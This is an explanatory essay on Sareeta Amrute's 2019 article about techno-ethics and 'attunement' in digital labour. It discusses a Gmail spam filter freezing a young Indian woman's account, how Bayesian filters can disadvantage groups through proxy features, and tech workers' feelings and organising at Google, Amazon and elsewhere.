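# Sareeta Amrute's "Of Techno-Ethics and Techno-Affects"

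## The article, its author and the ethics codes of its time

The anthropologist Sareeta Amrute published the article *Of Techno-Ethics and Techno-Affects* in *Feminist Review* in November 2019 (issue 123, pages 56 to 73). She proposes that digital workers can train themselves to recognise ethical problems as they take shape, and she calls this trained readiness "attunement".

Digital labour is all the work that digital technology depends on, including writing code, checking posts for a social media company and answering the phone in a call centre. In Amrute's view, public debate dwells on two sensational figures, the "brogrammer" (the loud young man who codes) and the call-centre worker. Digital labour also includes many other overlapping kinds of work, spread unevenly by race, gender, class and ability, and marked by the history of colonialism.

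Amrute aims to bring digital workers into the analysis of algorithmic systems and to count them among the designers of those systems. She wrote amid scandals over data mining, algorithmic racism and predictive policing, which is the use of software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. A study of such software can easily cover the vendor, the police and the people they police, but leave out the workers whose labour keeps it running. Her two aims depend on each other. Advice on spotting trouble early is of little use to workers who have no say in what gets built, and designers who are also subject to a system may know things about it that a manager does not. How much say a call-centre worker really has is a separate question. Amrute writes that digital labourers "need" to be counted among the designers, but this is a demand that firms can ignore.

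The title uses "affect" in a scholarly sense that is broader than its ordinary meaning, which is close to private emotion. Su, Lazar and Irani (2021), in *Critical Affects*, a study of how tech workers take public criticism of their industry, define affect as emotion or, more broadly, the capacity to affect others. For example, technology firms often expect optimism of their staff because it holds a team together and keeps the work moving, so an engineer's cheerfulness in a meeting affects the other people in the room, as gloom would. Techno-affects are feelings and senses that people and technical systems have trained together, and that prompt different kinds of ethical engagement. Techno-ethics is Amrute's name for an ethics to guide those who develop, use and make policy about technologies.

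She also relies on embodiment, the idea that people think and work with bodies. Bodies get tired, and other people read them as male or female, white or brown, able or disabled, and act accordingly. A phrase like "knowledge work" makes this easy to forget.

This account of the article is based on its abstract, a long passage from page 62 that the education researcher George Veletsianos quoted, and Su and colleagues' description of it.

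### Programmers in Berlin

Amrute holds a doctorate in anthropology from the University of Chicago. When the article appeared, she taught at the University of Washington in Seattle and was director of research at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. She is now Associate Professor of Strategic Design and Management at The New School, also in New York, where she and Andrew Shea run a lab on AI, ethics and creative labour.

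Amrute's first book, *Encoding Race, Encoding Class* (2016), is about programmers from India on short-term contracts in Berlin. It won the 2017 Diana Forsythe Prize, an award for anthropological work on science, technology and labour. To mark the prize, she wrote a post called *What Would A Techno-Ethics Look Like?* for Platypus, a blog on the anthropology of science and computing. In the post, published in January 2018, nearly two years before the article, she looks back at her fieldwork and sketches an ethics.

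Amrute originally set out to study how a law for regulating immigration and national identity fitted with an industry that needed programmers. At the time, newspapers, television and parliament were debating short-term visas for Indian workers. When she began to sit in the offices and talk to people, she found that the programmers cared about enjoying their lives as well as about their work. Their Euro-American managers were interested in the cultural knowledge they believed Indian programmers brought with them, which they hoped to use to develop India as a market for software and services.

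The book's main finding about race is that managers prized racial difference as a source of new ideas but also used it as an excuse to treat temporary workers differently. An Indian programmer could be seen as both a novelty and uncreative, replaceable labour in the same office. Some of the programmers' work was hard to see. Besides testing for bugs, they answered colleagues' questions about foreign cultures, which helped make the office friendly and cosmopolitan. Amrute treats both as labour and describes a struggle to have this labour recognised and rewarded.

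Amrute was most surprised that the programmers often criticised the industry that employed them, though seldom outright. Their criticism emerged through patterns of work, play and banter. They wanted to belong to an elite, cosmopolitan circle and chafed at being in what she calls "racially marked grunt labor categories".

This matters for the later article because it suggests that people inside the industry already perceive some of what is wrong with it. But the evidence is limited, because readers know the tacit criticism only through the ethnographer's interpretation, and another observer might have heard some of the same banter as ordinary grumbling. The complaints Amrute reports in the post also concern the programmers' own treatment, and someone who resents getting the dull work has not necessarily noticed that the software will harm a stranger. Connecting the two takes a further argument,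 which the post begins to make.

Part of that argument comes from Diana Forsythe, the anthropologist after whom the prize is named. Amrute discusses two strands of her research. In the first, Forsythe studied how people deal with medical technologies. Through long interviews after patients' appointments, she learned that migraine made sufferers think of death from a brain tumour or a stroke. The neurologists, whose job was to prescribe medication, had not recognised this. It was tacit knowledge, which people act on without stating, and it took patient ethnographic work to bring it out. Amrute concludes that such research can overturn assumptions and then help people to design things differently.

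Forsythe's second strand was about women in computer science, whose work was important to the laboratory but left out of accounts of it. In 1989 she described these women as both invisible and hyper-visible, because colleagues overlooked their labour but noticed them as an exotic and sexualised presence in a supposedly male domain. Similarly, Amrute credits her fieldwork in Berlin with teaching her to notice how technical workplaces diminish some bodies and exaggerate others, both of which happened to the Indian programmers there.

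### Three principles for a techno-ethics

Amrute begins her sketch of a techno-ethics with history. Most tech companies rely on temporary visas, which follow a long history of free and unfree migrant labour on the plantations of the British Empire and the railroads of the United States. Cloud computing uses old military bunkers and railway lines. She argues that an ethical response would draw on knowledge of how people's relationships with technologies change and aim to reduce domination. She then offers three principles as a start.

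Amrute first argues that "coding is labor". Coding can be fun, but it also means hunching over a laptop for hours, often on problems that the coder finds boring. It also depends on the work of janitors, cooks, messengers, box loaders, customer support technicians and content moderators. She expects two benefits from thinking about coding in this way. It would make coding seem less special, which matters because treating it as special encourages engineers and executives to separate solving a technical problem from what the solution does to a community. It would also place programmers in a wider circle of workers, who might decide together on the conditions of their labour and the ends it should serve.

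Workers who claim a say over the ends of their labour have to ask what the product is for and whom it will hurt, which takes them from workplace complaint to ethics. It is less certain that programmers will see themselves as part of such a group of workers. Su and colleagues cite research by Irani on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for little pay. The engineers who used it depended on that cheap labour for their productivity and their identity as engineers. This made solidarity with the people doing the tasks hard to build, and calling both groups workers does not remove the conflict of interest.

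According to the second principle, digital technologies have effects that nobody can always predict. Amrute compares software with a bridge. An engineer can test whether a bridge will withstand traffic, weather and wear, but software tests show only whether a program works within the limits of the project, and very little about what will happen once real people, or bots, use it. Good intentions and good testing are therefore not enough. She wants firms to set up sections that keep asking how a product has affected communities, especially underprivileged ones, and what uses they have found for it. The firms would then keep revising the product in response.

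The comparison slightly overstates what testing can show about bridges. A new road can empty one town and fill another, and no load test will predict that. Amrute identifies a difference between checking that a thing works and finding out what it does to people, and that difference applies to roads and bridges as much as to software. If anything, this correction strengthens her conclusion, since a firm can alter a program after release far more cheaply than a city can move a road.

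The third principle is that data triggers obligations. Sciences from botany to biomedicine grew by collecting cell lines, plants and knowledge from people across the world, many of them under colonial rule. Collectors took these without permission or payment, and those people had no say in what happened to them afterwards. Amrute notes that biomedicine now has stricter rules, at least on permission, and that communities can assert legal rights over local knowledge of plants and medicines. In January 2018 she saw nothing comparable in tech firms' routine data collection. She proposes thinking of data as something given, which calls for something in return, on terms worked out with the communities that produce it.

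Part of this has dated, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, tightened the rules on consent. But the regulation deals mainly with the individual whose data a firm holds. It does not oblige the firm to negotiate terms with a community or give it anything back, and those are the more demanding parts of Amrute's principle. They are also vaguer, since she does not say in the post who speaks for a community or what a fair return for a few million search queries would be.

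None of the three is specific enough to guide a programmer in a particular situation. Two describe the industry, and duties are supposed to follow from those descriptions. Only the third states a duty directly. Amrute seems to want them loose. At the end of the post she writes that principles may sometimes come from listening to how people live, and that such principles should leave a problem open to surprise and revision.

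### The ethics codes of 2019

Most of the ethics offered to technologists at the time was rule-based, meaning that someone set out principles, a code or a checklist in advance for practitioners to apply. A typical AI code of the period called for systems to be fair, transparent and accountable, and left engineers to work out what that meant for their own product. Companies, governments and universities all took part in this movement, and in October 2019 the news site VentureBeat ran an article on how to "operationalize" AI ethics, meaning how to put the principles into practice.

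Criticism of tech ethics appeared at the same time as the codes, and Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites many examples. Thomas Metzinger's article on the European Union's guidelines, in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, was headlined "Ethics washing made in Europe". Ethics-washing means using talk of ethics to look responsible while avoiding binding constraints, above all regulation. In June 2019 the *New Statesman* ran an article on how big technology companies fund the debate on AI ethics, and in December Rodrigo Ochigame, in *The Intercept*, accused the companies of manipulating academia to avoid regulation. *Quartz* criticised Stanford's new AI institute for being overwhelmingly white and male, and a piece in MIT's student newspaper put "ethical" in scare quotes when referring to the university's new College of Computing.

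Some of these critics objected to the motive behind the codes, and better wording would not have satisfied them. Others objected to who was involved in writing them. The editorial of *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a special journal issue on how tech ethics works in practice, lists among the open questions whose ethics the movement centres, whether ethics is the right frame for improving technology, and what "ethical" technology would be. The contributors disagree about the remedy. One argues for openly embracing politics in place of ethics. Elettra Bietti looks for a middle position between ethics-washing and "ethics-bashing", the wholesale dismissal of ethics as a sham. Salomé Viljoen answers the popular suggestion that law should be used instead by arguing that people fight over law just as they fight over ethics, and that law helped to structure the crises in the first place.

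Amrute's article belongs to this argument. In her abstract, she gives a fairly direct answer to the question of whose ethics should count: digital workers should be among the designers, and they can train their own judgement. She kept the word "ethics", which some of the critics were ready to drop.

Amrute was blunter about the codes in *Tech Colonialism Today*, a keynote she gave the same month, on 10 November 2019, to a conference of ethnographers who work in and around industry. She argued that the technology industry stands in a colonial relationship to the people outside its circle of power. She called the relationship hierarchical, extractive and exploitative, and said that its risks fall unevenly and that companies offer solutions for other people's good without treating those people as full participants. Ethics, she said, should be "something more than a list of rules" and something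 other than a cover for corporate misdeeds. One of her examples of how to proceed was again the Indian programmers in Berlin, who she said had used the formal properties of code to reflect on the limits on their own freedom to cross borders.

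## What attunement means, and the case of a blocked email account

Techno-affects, the senses that people and technical systems train together, "prompt different kinds of ethical engagements" (Amrute, quoted in Su and colleagues). This claim is modest because it allows that an engineer may feel uneasy about a product and be wrong about it.

Attunement is the tuning of these senses. In her November 2019 keynote, Amrute described it as "a tuning in to an atmosphere that gives rise to a critique". For example, an engineer in a planning meeting might grow uncomfortable with a new feature before she can say why, while everyone else is cheerful about it. She has picked up something about the situation, and pursuing the feeling may lead her to an objection. Amrute thinks people develop this ability slowly, at work and in everyday life, and maintain it by repeatedly criticising, imagining an alternative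 and putting it into practice. She wants them to keep asking who gets to decide, take part and dissent.

It is less clear whether workers already have this ability. In her abstract, Amrute writes that they "might train themselves", which suggests they don't have it yet. Su and colleagues take her to mean that workers may already be sensitive to many ethical concerns but still need to put them into words and act on them. Both can be true, since people can train an ability they already have, but the practical advice differs. A firm whose engineers don't notice ethical concerns should teach them to, while a firm whose engineers notice many but keep quiet should find out why.

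### Fitting in and noticing

Amrute also uses "attunement" in a sense that seems almost opposite. Corporeal attunement includes how people learn to move, write and present themselves to match a technical system's profile of a successful user. Someone who has learned this well fits in, whereas the uncomfortable engineer has noticed something wrong with the system.

The keynote suggests how the two might connect. People's bodies, Amrute said, "never quite fit the frames and narratives that are told about them", and this mismatch gives them an ability to tune into a situation. The full argument might be that people train themselves to become the kind of person a system or workplace presupposes, but some cannot fully do so. They keep running into the expectation, so they can see it and criticise it, while those who meet it easily may never learn that it exists. This is a reconstruction from the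 keynote, and the article may argue the point differently.

In an interview with Jennings, *Agency & Tech Colonialism*, Amrute gave an example that fits the reconstruction well. Advocates of free software hold that nobody should own code and that anyone should be able to change it. The immigrant coders she studied saw a contradiction, because the code was supposed to be free while visas and the office division of labour restricted the people writing it. She borrows the philosopher Michel Foucault's term "counter-conduct" for practices that grow out of an existing structure but move in a different direction.

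The step from misfit to insight is doubtful, because a person who keeps failing to meet an expectation may blame herself or simply be confused.

The word "attunement" has a long history outside tech ethics. Brigstocke and Noorani (2016), in *Post-human Attunements*, trace it to the German *Stimmung*, a musical term that Immanuel Kant used for a playful harmony between imagination and understanding. For Martin Heidegger, attunements were moods that dispose people towards their surroundings without their knowing it. The psychologist Daniel Stern's version is closer to empathy, and recent writers speak of attuning to things on scales that people can barely perceive, such as the climate or nuclear waste. Heidegger's version would fit Amrute's argument awkwardly, because he held that trying to make an attunement conscious destroys it, and workers have to make it conscious if they are to train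 themselves to recognise a problem and then raise it with a manager.

There is no firm evidence that Amrute took the idea of attunement from Kathleen Stewart, the obvious source in anthropology, who published the article *Atmospheric Attunements* in 2011. Amrute's phrase about tuning in to an atmosphere does sound like Stewart. Su and colleagues say they took their writing style from Stewart, but that isn't evidence of her influence on Amrute. The works cited in the keynote, which Jennings printed with the interview, do not include Stewart. A catalogue entry for Amrute's article counts ten references but displays only two, by Foucault and the political theorist Achille Mbembe, so the other eight could include Stewart.

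### Munawar's account

Amrute illustrates corporeal attunement with a case from Kathryn Zyskowski's *Certifying India* (2018), a doctoral dissertation based on fifteen months of fieldwork at computer-training centres in Hyderabad. Amrute chaired the committee that examined it.

Amrute describes a young Muslim woman called Munawar, who asked Zyskowski to help her open a Gmail account in 2015. Munawar wanted an address containing 786, an auspicious number that stands for the opening words of the Quran. Gmail rejected it because so many others use that number. She got a different address, but while she was sending test emails, the spam filter classed the account as a likely fake and disabled it. Zyskowski then sent it several emails in careful, standard American English, and Gmail restored the account. Amrute concludes that Munawar had to give up the sign of her everyday faith to be recognised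 as a user, and that she could not have done so without an anthropologist trained in the United States. She writes that people who lack the right manner become "risky subjects" for surveillance at the edges of these systems.

The blocked account could have hurt Munawar's chances of finding work. She had won two scholarships and completed two years of a degree before she lost a kidney to an illness and had to leave. Her medicines cost 15,000 rupees a month. She planned to earn a certificate, work for a few years and go back to study. Zyskowski reports that employers often asked applicants to send and receive a trial email. An employer who never received Munawar's would probably have concluded that she could not use email.

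Zyskowski's account differs from Amrute's in ways that affect the argument. In it, Munawar settled on 11 because someone else had already registered her name followed by 786, the auspicious number, and no two people can have the same address. Wanting 786 did put her at a slight disadvantage, since addresses with popular numbers get taken, but nothing in this part of the story suggests a filter that disfavours Muslims.

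She then sent one message, which read "Hai madam how are . this is munawar." It never arrived, not even in Zyskowski's spam folder. Zyskowski wrote back, and when Munawar refreshed the page, she had to sign in again and found a notice that Gmail had frozen the account. The notice listed several possible reasons, including that she appeared to be a spammer. Zyskowski sent two short, correctly punctuated emails, the second with a draft of Munawar's résumé attached. Munawar's next message reached Zyskowski's spam folder, and Zyskowski marked it "not spam" by hand.

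Zyskowski's "best guess" is that Munawar's grammar and spelling, together with her name and location, made her look like a spammer. That is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. The account was minutes old. Students at the centre often set up email accounts between lessons, and a run of new accounts from the same few computers might look suspicious whoever opened them. The order of events also doesn't show that Zyskowski's good English unlocked the account, because signing in again or a short delay might have done so. Amrute goes further, writing that Zyskowski "was able to retrain the algorithm" and listing Zyskowski's location in the United States among the reasons. But Zyskowski was sitting beside Munawar in Hyderabad, and she wrote in one of her emails that she was at the training centre.

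The case is also an odd illustration of a body learning to fit a profile, since Zyskowski wrote the careful emails. Someone with better standing vouched for Munawar, or seemed to, but Munawar did not learn to write like an American that afternoon. Other parts of the dissertation show corporeal attunement more directly. Students learn how to drag a mouse, sit at a computer, speak in class and dress for an office. Munawar had to learn what "compose" and "subject" meant before she could write to anyone, because the inbox was in English.

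### How a sieve can single out a group

Amrute and Zyskowski both describe the spam filter as a sieve, an idea they take from the anthropologist Paul Kockelman. He defines a sieve as any device that separates desired materials from undesired ones. A kitchen sieve sorts by size, and a spam filter sorts by features such as letters, words and the technical headers of a message. Zyskowski adds senders' names and grammar.

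Kockelman, in *The anthropology of an equation*, analyses the equation behind such filters, which also underlies diagnostic tests and risk assessment. This is Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. For a message with some feature F, it gives

P(spam | F) = P(F | spam) × P(spam) / P(F)

In an invented example, half of 1,000 messages are spam. A certain misspelling occurs in 100 of the spam messages and 10 of the genuine ones, so a message containing it has about a 91 per cent chance of being spam. A filter blocks every message with the misspelling. But only 50 of the genuine messages come from people still learning English, and they wrote all ten of the genuine messages that contain it. The filter therefore blocks a fifth of the learners' genuine mail and none of anyone else's, even though nobody designed it to look for learners and most of what it blocks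 is spam.

The same thing can happen when a filter weighs many features, as Gmail's does. Location could work in a similar way. Zyskowski notes that India had been named the top spamming country in 2012. A real correlation like this helps a filter catch spam, but it also disadvantages every honest Indian sender.

Amrute emphasises that the sieve works recursively. The filter correlates traits with fraud and builds a profile of a fraudulent account, which also marks out a population. New results then feed back into the profile. Kockelman, as Zyskowski quotes him, observes that the values inside such a program are usually "steps ahead of the consciousness of the programmers". If so, an engineer could read every line of the code and find no instruction that disadvantages anyone.

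The people a filter of this kind misclassifies are the ones who have to adapt, and this part of Amrute's conclusion holds despite the doubts about Munawar's case. Whatever froze the account, Munawar had to look genuine without any way of knowing how. Brigstocke and Noorani, following the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed, warn of a similar danger in the word "attunement", because when harmony is the ideal, people who seem out of tune start to look threatening.

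### What a rule would have caught

A ban on using religion or nationality as an input might well have caught nothing, because a filter can sort by spelling, names and locations. In her interview with Jennings, Amrute complained that the word "bias" can suggest that engineers will solve discrimination by building systems that are blind to race or gender. More careful rules also cover proxies, features that stand in for a protected category, as a first name may for a religion. Amrute considers such rules more sophisticated but says that a focus on bias can still distract from questions about what a system is for, what its limits should be and who decided. Those questions are fairly easy to answer for a spam filter, since nearly everyone wants one. It is harder to say how many genuine users a company may lock out to stop spammers, and what those users can do about it.

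A rule about results would have been more useful. It could require Google to compare how often it freezes genuine accounts in different groups and to explain or remove large gaps. Such an audit could confirm or refute Zyskowski's guess, which sensitivity in one classroom cannot do. But the auditors would have to choose which groups to compare, and without Zyskowski's observation they might not think to include people writing their first email in a language they are still learning. The general danger was already known. A 2014 White House report, which Zyskowski quotes, warned that neutral-looking algorithms could bring "redlining" to the digital economy. Redlining was the practice of denying loans and other services to people in certain neighbourhoods, often Black ones.

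The case is weaker as evidence that people who do not fit a system notice how it excludes them. Munawar was the one affected, but she asked what a spammer was and why she should look like one. Amrute expects this, writing that people whom such systems exclude may not even know it and may react with perplexity. Zyskowski, who fitted the system well and happened to be sitting next to Munawar, suspected a pattern. She had used Gmail for years without seeing that notice, so she could tell that something unusual had happened, and she had read research on biased algorithms. She did not have the heart to tell Munawar her suspicion.

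Neither woman could change the filter, beyond Zyskowski's click on "not spam". Amrute wants to train digital workers, but none appears in this story. A support worker in India who handles complaints about frozen accounts might know that the names are ordinary and recognise the English as a learner's. That worker would be far better placed than Munawar to see a pattern, and better placed than most engineers to see it early. This example would support Amrute's demand that firms count such people among the designers, but it is hypothetical.

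### Ethical sensitivity, care and felt ethics

Several other scholars have described a capacity to notice ethical problems. The idea closest to attunement is ethical sensitivity, which Boyd and Shilton (2021) examined in a review of 108 studies from fields such as medicine and accounting. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) summarises Boyd and Shilton's model as three steps: recognition (noticing an ethical problem), particularisation (understanding the situation that creates it) and judgment (deciding what to do). Zyskowski went through all three when she saw that the freeze was more than a nuisance, worked out a possible cause and wrote the careful emails.

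The model divides the process more clearly than Amrute does, and a researcher could test people on each step. It does not explain why one person in a room recognises a problem that the others miss, which Amrute attributes to the different bodies and histories people bring to work. Rattay and colleagues point out that researchers on technology design have studied ethical sensitivity as a property of individuals, although people usually design in teams.

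They also warn that people who see a moral obligation and are unsure whether they can meet it suffer moral stress, a state of anxiety and unrest that researchers know well from nursing. It is easy to imagine such stress in a case from Amrute's keynote. She recounts Lilly Irani's study of designers who discovered excess fluoride in the local water while developing a water filter in India. The villagers cared a great deal about water quality, but fluoride was outside the project, so the designers had to go on improving a filter that already worked. They had noticed the problem in time, but they needed permission to work on it, which training in attunement would not have given them.

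The ethics of care is a feminist tradition in moral philosophy that starts from the needs of particular people and from relationships of dependence, rather than from impartial principles. In her abstract, Amrute places attunements close to this tradition by presenting them as a way to understand what "forms of care" might look like for the digital worker. She had already called for "regimes of care" to reduce domination in her 2018 blog post, so she does not treat care as a purely personal virtue. Zyskowski cared for Munawar by getting her account working and sparing her feelings, but a regime of care would also have to change the filter so that the next student did not have the same problem.

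Garrett, Popova and colleagues (2023), in *Felt Ethics*, offer a parallel from interaction design. They practise soma design, in which designers work from their own bodily experience, and, like many care ethicists, they reject the separation of reason from emotion. Their example is a water faucet designed to let people use their senses to appreciate the flow of water. They use "ethical sensibilities" to mean sensitivities towards oneself, other people and situations, including the ability to recognise when a situation calls for action. Designers cultivate these by paying close attention to their bodies, disrupting their habits until they feel discomfort, and discussing the results with colleagues. Garrett and colleagues do not present this as a road map to more ethical practice.

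This is more specific than any known writing by Amrute on how training might proceed. It also assumes that designers have time to train and control over what they make, whereas many of the workers Amrute describes have had their senses trained by jobs they did not design. It suits a faucet better than a spam filter. A designer can run water over her hands and feel whether the flow is pleasant, but if she writes fluent English, she will not feel in her own body that a filter is freezing Munawar's account. Garrett and colleagues ask designers to pay attention to the limits of their own bodies and experience, which for a filter used by strangers in another country means finding some of those strangers and asking them about it.

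## Tech workers' feelings as a source of protest

Zyskowski and the designers of the Indian water filter all noticed a problem they could do little about alone. Amrute's article also deals with workers who acted together. According to Su and colleagues, she argues that tech workers bring complex histories to their jobs, shaped by gender, race, colonialism, immigration, disability and other differences. They therefore react unpredictably to ethical dilemmas at work, and some of these reactions can lead to collective action. Amrute hopes that such reactions will break through the optimism that companies expect of their staff.

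The word "unpredictable" makes this argument hard to test. If one engineer from an immigrant family refuses to work on border surveillance and another volunteers for it, both fit the argument. But Amrute is arguing that feelings can lead to protest, and one real case is enough to show that. She offers two, the staff protests against military surveillance work at Google and against environmental waste at Amazon. Later interview studies help to answer the separate question of how often feelings lead to protest.

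### The protests at Google and Amazon

The Google case is almost certainly the protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and some resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons. Many of the worker-organisers interviewed years later for *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) drew inspiration from campaigns like this one.

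The employees changed what Google did but had much less effect on the military, because the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In February 2025, Google also removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

The Amazon campaign that best fits the description concerned the climate. In April 2019 thousands of employees signed an open letter asking for a company-wide plan to cut carbon emissions. They also supported a shareholder resolution asking for the same, which failed in May. On 19 September, the day before a planned walkout, Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, promised that Amazon would be carbon neutral by 2040. The timing suggests the employees' pressure mattered, though Amazon also had customers and regulators to think about. Amazon refused another of their demands, to stop providing specialised cloud services to oil and gas companies. In April 2020 it fired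 two of the campaign's leaders, saying they had broken company policies. They complained to the federal labour board that the firings were illegal retaliation, and Amazon settled the case in 2021.

Amrute's article appeared before the firings, so she could not have taken them into account. We also can't tell from the outcomes what part feelings played. An employee might have signed the Maven letter out of dread at what drones do, or because they accepted a simple rule against building weapons. To find out, we would have to ask people what they felt and what they did about it.

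### The emotional habitus of tech work

Su and colleagues asked similar questions, though not about these two campaigns. They interviewed 19 tech workers in technical or design roles, mostly non-managers, about working in an industry that much of the public had turned against. Each interviewee sketched a memorable criticism from outside the company, then described who had made it, how it felt and what they did in response.

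The researchers turned the transcripts into short scenes in the present tense and the third person, following Kathleen Stewart's attempt to slow the jump from an experience to a judgement about it. They stayed close to the interviewees' words and sent the interviewees the scenes to check, but the scenes are not quotations and sometimes join separate parts of an interview into one story. Because 15 of the 19 people came through personal contacts, the study is better evidence of how such feelings work than of how common they are.

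One interviewee, given the pseudonym Morgan, drew her company as a house where engineers type among flowers while hot red clouds approach. She drew herself outside on a ladder, knocking on the windows. When she passes on users' stories, managers reply that it is just one person, and developers ask what she wants them to build.

Su and colleagues explain such scenes with the sociologist Deborah Gould's idea of an emotional habitus, a group's lasting, learned sense of what to feel and how to show it. People absorb it so thoroughly that the feelings seem entirely their own. In tech work, the habitus favours optimism and rationality. A good criticism comes with data, avoids attacking anyone and proposes a solution.

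This habitus makes some kinds of action easier. Kerry, an engineer, had learned to get a problem fixed at his company by describing it together with a solution, getting help from a senior engineer and taking it to the managers who could schedule the work. Emery, a researcher, earned credit for stopping bad products before release. Employees are not allowed to discuss such work, so outsiders never hear of it, and several interviewees resented critics who assumed that nobody inside had thought of the problem.

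The same habitus makes it hard to argue that a product should not exist. Charlie, a data scientist, complained that his friends wanted his company to fix everything from colonialism to capitalism. He wanted a practical proposal and suspected that only his quitting would satisfy them. His frustration is understandable, since he could not have fixed colonialism. But someone who considers only problems with an engineering solution rules out many of the questions Amrute wants workers to ask, such as who decides what a system is for.

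Some of the findings support Amrute's hope. Gould's own research shows that a habitus can change. AIDS activists in the United States first felt that they should be noble and stoic. In 1986 the Supreme Court refused to protect consensual gay sex, and the shock made anger acceptable and defiant protest thinkable. Su and colleagues suggest that the 2016 presidential election may have had a similar effect on tech workers, since the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of workers and organisers, grew rapidly afterwards. In its "workers' inquiry" sessions, small groups describe their jobs and grievances and work out how these relate to the company's profits, without the cheerfulness expected at an ordinary networking event.

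Other scenes suggest that Amrute's account of where dissent comes from needs qualifying. Dakota, a first-generation Caribbean immigrant, grew up as the only person of colour in his class in Florida, where other children called him racist names. Amrute has this kind of history in mind, but it helped Dakota withstand hostility. When strangers on the subway abused him over the company logo on his bag, he put his headphones back on, and he later said that such experiences toughen the skin "like scales". Charlie had learned in the Air Force not to take hostility to a uniform personally, and he applied that lesson to his job in tech.

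Interviewees who became more critical had often learned from someone else. Tate changed his mind through friends in graduate school. Frankie was moved by a walkout over sexual harassment until her mother, a veteran of civil rights campaigns, pointed out that executives had approved it by email the night before, which defeated its purpose. A sample of nineteen people is too small to settle the matter, but these cases suggest that a difficult history may not make someone a critic unless other people help them interpret it.

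Workers may also have no safe place to express their feelings. Kris worried that his company might fire him for what he wrote in a private chat with friends from his band. Pat left an article about her company open on her screen for a long time, perhaps hoping that a like-minded colleague would see it.

### Unspoken ethics and the question of who should act

Amrute returned to the subject in *Understanding Tech Ethics from the Ground Up with Sareeta Amrute* (2022), an episode of the podcast The Good Robot. She said technologists already have ethics, though these may be unspoken, automatic or only half conscious, and embedded in the way they make things. She thinks researchers should first find out what these everyday ethics are, and then look at people on the margins of a company, including content moderators and catering staff.

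Charlie's belief that a fair critic offers something practical is an ethic, though not necessarily a good one, and his colleagues probably share it. If Amrute is right, attunement has to compete with a sense of decency that the workplace has already trained. That is harder than teaching ethics to people who have none, but it may also be more promising, because an organiser can appeal to values the engineers already hold.

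She was less sure about written policy. She told The Good Robot that people need it to point to when they hold the powerful to account, but that change comes mainly from one-on-one conversations and from groups that build power inside and outside organisations. She gave the example of caste, which Twitter and Facebook added to their hate speech policies after a lot of activism. By her recollection, more than ten years passed before Twitter's users could choose caste from the menu for reporting abuse. Getting the menu changed took a second campaign. She suggested that the policy team may have had less power than the product teams.

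A worker who sees such a gap must also decide whose job it is to close it. Popova and colleagues (2024), in *Who Should Act?*, interviewed people in Scandinavian countries who design interactive technology or develop AI. They distinguished three stances: people take responsibility themselves (the I-stance), share it with a group (the we-stance), or assign it to someone else, such as a manager, a client or a regulator (the they-stance). The I-stance exposes people to emotional strain and to material risks such as losing a job. The we-stance and they-stance let them keep some distance from the results of their work.

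The finding about "we" is awkward for anyone who hopes for collective action. A union can say "We are all responsible" before a strike, but a team can also say it when nobody intends to do anything. The difference is probably whether the group has agreed on who will do what. Sharing a feeling does not create that agreement, so someone has to organise it.

### Disillusioned workers and organised ones

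Disillusionment alone does not seem to be enough to make tech workers protest. *The Cruel Optimism of Tech Work* (So, Sou and colleagues, 2025), which cites Amrute's article, studied 29 US tech workers who had lost their jobs in the mass layoffs that began in late 2022. Over five weeks in 2023, the participants completed creative reflection activities, discussed their answers in a private Slack group and took part in focus groups. They had many complaints about the industry, which some compared to a cult with company values as its scripture. Others had hoped to change humanity and had ended up, as Samuel So told UW News, "just moving pixels around".

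Most of them still planned to stay in tech. To explain this, So and colleagues use the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of cruel optimism, in which people desire something that harms their well-being. People hold on to the promise of security and a good life in a tech job even while the industry makes them insecure and unhappy. Berlant's idea fits the mixed feelings well. A plainer explanation is that tech jobs pay well and people who have just lost one need another. Both may be true, and it would be hard to tell them apart by asking people how they feel.

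The participants dealt with their discontent mostly as individuals. Some decided that work is just work and that they would put their own interests before the company's. In So's view, this has some value but can isolate people or leave them resigned to the way things are. The group wanted to resist but felt powerless to do so. It had "mixed enthusiasm" for unions, according to GeekWire, and some members thought a union would clash with the industry's competitive, entrepreneurial spirit. Amrute sees this reaction as less hopeful. These workers felt that something was wrong, and this led many of them to expect less of their jobs.

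So argues that telling trusted colleagues about a grievance is already a form of organising, and a few participants had done this for the first time during the study. This seems a generous definition of organising. In an article reposted by Newswav, a laid-off worker named Julia described a group chat called "LinkedInferno", where women in tech support one another through job loss. A chat like this could grow into a campaign, but it may support its members well without becoming one.

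Sum and colleagues looked at people who had gone further. They interviewed 44 US worker-organisers from 28 workplaces, including engineers, customer support staff, logistics workers and union employees. Their study does not cite Amrute, so it is useful as independent evidence. But the researchers chose people who were already organising, so they could not learn how many others had the same feelings and did nothing. Most interviewees were also full-time employees of technology companies. Only a handful were platform or logistics workers, and none were cleaners or canteen staff, although such workers are central to Amrute's idea of digital labour.

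In this group, concern for other people was hard to separate from concern for one's own job. Most campaigns put pay and job security first, but many organisers also opposed their companies' part in policing, war and climate change. One data worker realised that data they had labelled might have helped to train AI weapons. They were horrified and infuriated, because nobody had asked for their consent and they could not take the data back. This is a very clear example of what Amrute describes, a worker far from the centre of the industry whose feelings about a product become a reason to resist it.

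The organisers also described how feeling turns into action. An engineer explained that software skills help little in building a union, which depends on one-on-one conversations and "really deeply understanding your coworkers. It's emotions." Amrute said something very similar on the podcast. Several interviewees thought that tech workers rely too much on tools, data and security measures, which can make colleagues feel distrusted. Some workers had brought into their own unions the same habit of looking for a technical solution that Su and colleagues found in responses to criticism.

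At some companies, workers started a union drive after an outspoken colleague was fired, while at others they kept quiet for fear of being laid off next. One union dissolved after the company offered every employee money to leave. Workers on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign employee's right to stay in the country to a job, had to be careful because they could be deported if they lost theirs. One organiser reported that layoffs had hit Black and trans employees especially hard.

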